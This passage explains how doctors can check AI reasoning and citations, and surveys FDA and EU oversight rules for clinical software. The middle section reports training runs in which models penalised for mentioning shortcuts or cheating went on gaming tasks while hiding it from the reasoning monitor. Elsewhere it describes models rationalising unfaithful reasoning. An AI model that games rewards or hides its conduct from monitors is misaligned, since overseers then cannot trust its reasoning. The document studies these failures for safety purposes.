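A medical record contains many such hints. If the notes include a consultant's guess that a patient has lymphoma, the model may repeat the guess and justify it with findings from the scan. The doctor would mistake this for an independent opinion and count the consultant's guess twice.

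Later results were more mixed. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that R1 described the influence of a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary model from the same company. The difference between 59% and Anthropic's 39% shows how much the score depends on which hints are used. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2025 that when a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, its written reasoning almost always showed that it had done so.

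METR's result suggests that written reasoning is more trustworthy when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps, because the steps then have to appear in the text. If the model can reach the answer without them, as it can by copying a consultant's guess, the text may not show how it got there. A long dose calculation is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer than a paragraph justifying a familiar diagnosis.

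These tests are limited because they used artificial hints and models that are now old. A low score shows that the reasoning left out something important, but not that everything else in it was false. A high score on planted hints doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will include other influences on the answer.

Researchers can test whether the words highlighted as reasons for an AI's output are the real ones by deleting or masking them and seeing whether the output changes. If it stays the same, those words probably weren't the reason for it. Sun notes that scoring words one at a time misses cases in which two words matter only together. For example, "penicillin" is harmless in a list of allergies or a prescription alone, but if it appears in both, a doctor needs to see both mentions.

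### Penalising the words instead of the behaviour

Trying to make a model's reasoning more honest by penalising the model whenever that reasoning reveals misconduct can go wrong, as a training run at Google shows. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, was also affecting the model's written reasoning.

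During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This comparison is good evidence that pressure from the grading process caused the model to mention shortcuts less.

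If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, a batch of solutions that started with 100 shortcuts, 11 of them unmentioned, would have ended with 126, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen the number of mentioned shortcuts fall from 89 to 80 and might have concluded that the model was improving.

It was a single small run, but OpenAI researchers had reported a similar effect in March 2025. When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

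A medical AI developer who trains a model on doctors' ratings of its reasons could create the same pressure, even with good intentions. Developers who want the model's written reasoning to remain useful as evidence should therefore base rewards only on its answers.

### Whether the source supports the claim

A doctor who can check an answer directly has less need to know how the model reached it, and citations are meant to make that check possible. Early chatbots answered without looking up sources and often invented references. Many tools now use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and write their answers from what they find. This makes invented references less likely, but the model can still misreport a real document.

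*Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, sorted citations into four groups:

| | The information is in the source | The information is not in the source |
|---|---|---|
| **The source is the one cited** | Sound citation | Real source, invented content |
| **The source is not the one cited** | Wrong label, but the linked page has the information | Invented source and content |

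The top right-hand group is the most dangerous for a busy reader. Its citations pass a quick check because the links work and the journals are respectable.

In SourceCheckup, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues measured how often the sources that language models cite support their medical answers. They put 800 medical questions to seven models, split the answers into separate statements, and had another language model judge whether the cited pages supported each one. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported, depending on the model. Even for GPT-4o with web search, nearly half of the answers were not fully supported, and the cited pages did not support about 30% of the individual statements.

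The automated judge agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors 88% of the time, so the 30% figure is uncertain. If the judge misjudged supported and unsupported statements at the same rate, the true share would be about 24%. An unsupported statement may still be true, but a doctor can't verify it from the cited page.

AI tools for legal research have the same problem. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested commercial tools on more than 200 questions, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Searching real cases helped, but a lawyer would still have had to read the cases to check the answers.

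Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the percentages are a poor guide to current tools. Rates may also vary by subject. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found differences among ten topics in intensive care for the brain, although one expert chose the topics and the models had no documents to search. A hospital considering a tool should therefore measure how often its citations support its answers to the hospital's own doctors' questions.

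One way to improve the support for an answer is to check each claim separately. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* explains that retrieval alone does not validate each claim in a long answer, trace it to its source or correct it. Atomic fact-checking splits the answer into single claims and does all three for each one. The doctor then has to rely on an automated checker, which can also be wrong, but can easily inspect its work because each claim is linked to its own source.

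### Citations that reassure without being read

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even random ones. Participants asked the chatbot questions and saw answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

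The first result is stronger because the researchers controlled which citations people saw, whereas people chose whether to check them, so those who checked may already have been suspicious. A random citation contains no information about whether an answer is right, so it should not have increased trust.

In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said in interviews that checking a model's references gave them a sense of security. They described looking at a source's reliability and methods. These checks are sensible, but a reliable source may still not contain the claim the model cites it for.

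### Checking one clinical claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance* proposes asking whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the particular user and what they intend to do. It warns that citations, as usually displayed, often show only that the source exists.

Suppose a tool tells a doctor that the drug dapagliflozin "cuts the risk of death in heart failure by 26%" and links to DAPA-HF, a trial that McMurray and colleagues published in 2019. The sentence is invented, but the trial is real. The doctor can check the claim as follows:

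1. **Open the source.** The link leads to the right paper, which reports on 4,744 patients who received either the drug or a placebo.
2. **Find the passage.** The number is there. The paper gives a hazard ratio of 0.74, which means that the rate of the main outcome was 26% lower with the drug.
3. **Compare the outcome.** The main outcome was worsening heart failure or death from cardiovascular causes, counted together. For death from any cause, the reduction was 17%.
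4. **Compare the population.** The trial enrolled people whose hearts pumped out 40% or less of the blood in the main chamber with each beat. If this patient's figure is 55%, the trial did not study people like this patient.
5. **Compare the strength.** A large randomised trial is strong evidence for the patients it covers. Over about 18 months, 11.6% of those on the drug died, compared with 13.9% of those on the placebo, so about 43 people had to take it for one to avoid death.

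The tool had found a real source and copied a real number, but attached it to the wrong outcome and the wrong kind of patient. A doctor who stopped at the second step would have missed both errors. A better source for this patient is DELIVER, a later trial in people whose ejection fraction was above 40%. In that trial, the drug reduced episodes of worsening heart failure but did not clearly reduce deaths.

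Checking a claim against its source takes several minutes, and an answer may contain a dozen claims, so a doctor should start with the claim the decision depends on. The tool could save time by showing the relevant passage from the source, along with the population and outcome studied.

### True evidence, chosen one-sidedly

An answer can pass all five steps and still mislead by leaving out evidence. Suppose there are ten equally good studies of a treatment. Five found that it works and five found that it doesn't, and each finding is three times as likely to occur if it is true as if it is false. The findings cancel out, so a doctor who started with even odds should stay at 50%. But if the software cites only three of the favourable studies, all accurately, and the doctor treats them as a fair sample, the doctor's odds that the treatment works become 27 to 1, or about 96%.

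The doctor is mistaken to ignore how the software chose the studies. If it would have found three favourable studies whether or not the treatment worked, finding them is not evidence that the treatment works. As a simple precaution, the doctor can start a new conversation and ask for the best evidence against the treatment. If the second list is as strong as the first, neither should influence the decision much by itself.

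Arcuschin and colleagues tested models with a similar reversal in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then separately asked the same question with the two things swapped. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong once, but its written reasoning often made each answer look justified. GPT-4o mini rationalised this way on 13% of the question pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 0.04% when it reasoned before answering.

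That is encouraging, but each of these questions had a single correct answer that a model could look up or remember. Many medical questions have real evidence on both sides, so a model can argue for either side without stating anything false.

### Software that US law exempts

In the United States, whether a professional can check software's reasons partly determines how the law treats it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical software from the definition of a medical device, and therefore from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency last revised on 29 January, explains the four criteria that software must meet:

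1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as the patient's record or published studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without directing the decision.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

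The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the information the software uses and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing data.

In two of the FDA's examples, whether a program is exempt depends on the sources it gives the doctor. One program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, and the other ranks depression treatments in the same way. The cancer program qualifies for the exemption because it provides the full study reports, a short summary of each study's strength, and the studies that best match the patient. The depression program identifies the patient information it uses but doesn't provide the full reports or the best-matching studies, so the FDA treats it as a device.

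In another example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. Despite this large training set, it is a device because the doctor cannot see exactly what information it considers, whether its data represent the doctor's own patients, or which variables most influenced its suggestions.

The FDA usually treats software for urgent decisions as a device, however well the software explains its recommendations. It reasons that a professional with little time cannot review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias is stronger under time pressure. Software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn of a patient's deterioration is therefore a device. Analyzing the earlier January version, the National Law Review noted that "time-critical" could cover many health-care settings.

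The exemption's requirement for located sources and enough time to read them fits the experimental evidence quite well. But the exemption depends on what the software is intended to let a doctor do, and in the experiments many people with access to evidence did not read it. The FDA says that developers may need to test usability "in some cases", but it does not set a minimum rate of citation support or require a test of whether stated reasons are faithful. A complex or secret model can also qualify if its developer provides enough information about it. The exemption therefore requires answers that doctors can check, but not an inherently interpretable model.

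The 2026 guidance also permits single recommendations more explicitly than the 2022 version did, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. But the software has to rule out the alternatives as inappropriate, and a doctor who sees one option may not think to question that step.

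### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act does not exempt software because its reasons are checkable. It requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, under which providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
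- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or override the output, or stop the system.

Article 14 mentions interpretation tools but does not require a readable model or a source for every claim. For automation bias, it requires only that people be enabled to stay aware of it, and awareness may not be enough. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew the aid could be wrong and still followed many of its false instructions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital that gives a doctor two minutes for each case can undo the effect of a well-designed warning.

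Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some tools for judges and employers, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. According to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a law firm's briefing, the later date covers most medical devices that use AI. Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

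Medical devices may never become subject to Article 14. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would remove them from the Act's high-risk requirements but let the Commission adopt specific rules for them later. According to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), the European Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 on simplifying the device regulations. If the proposal becomes law and the Commission adopts no such rules, Article 14 will cover a tool that helps a judge research a case but not one that helps a radiologist read a scan.
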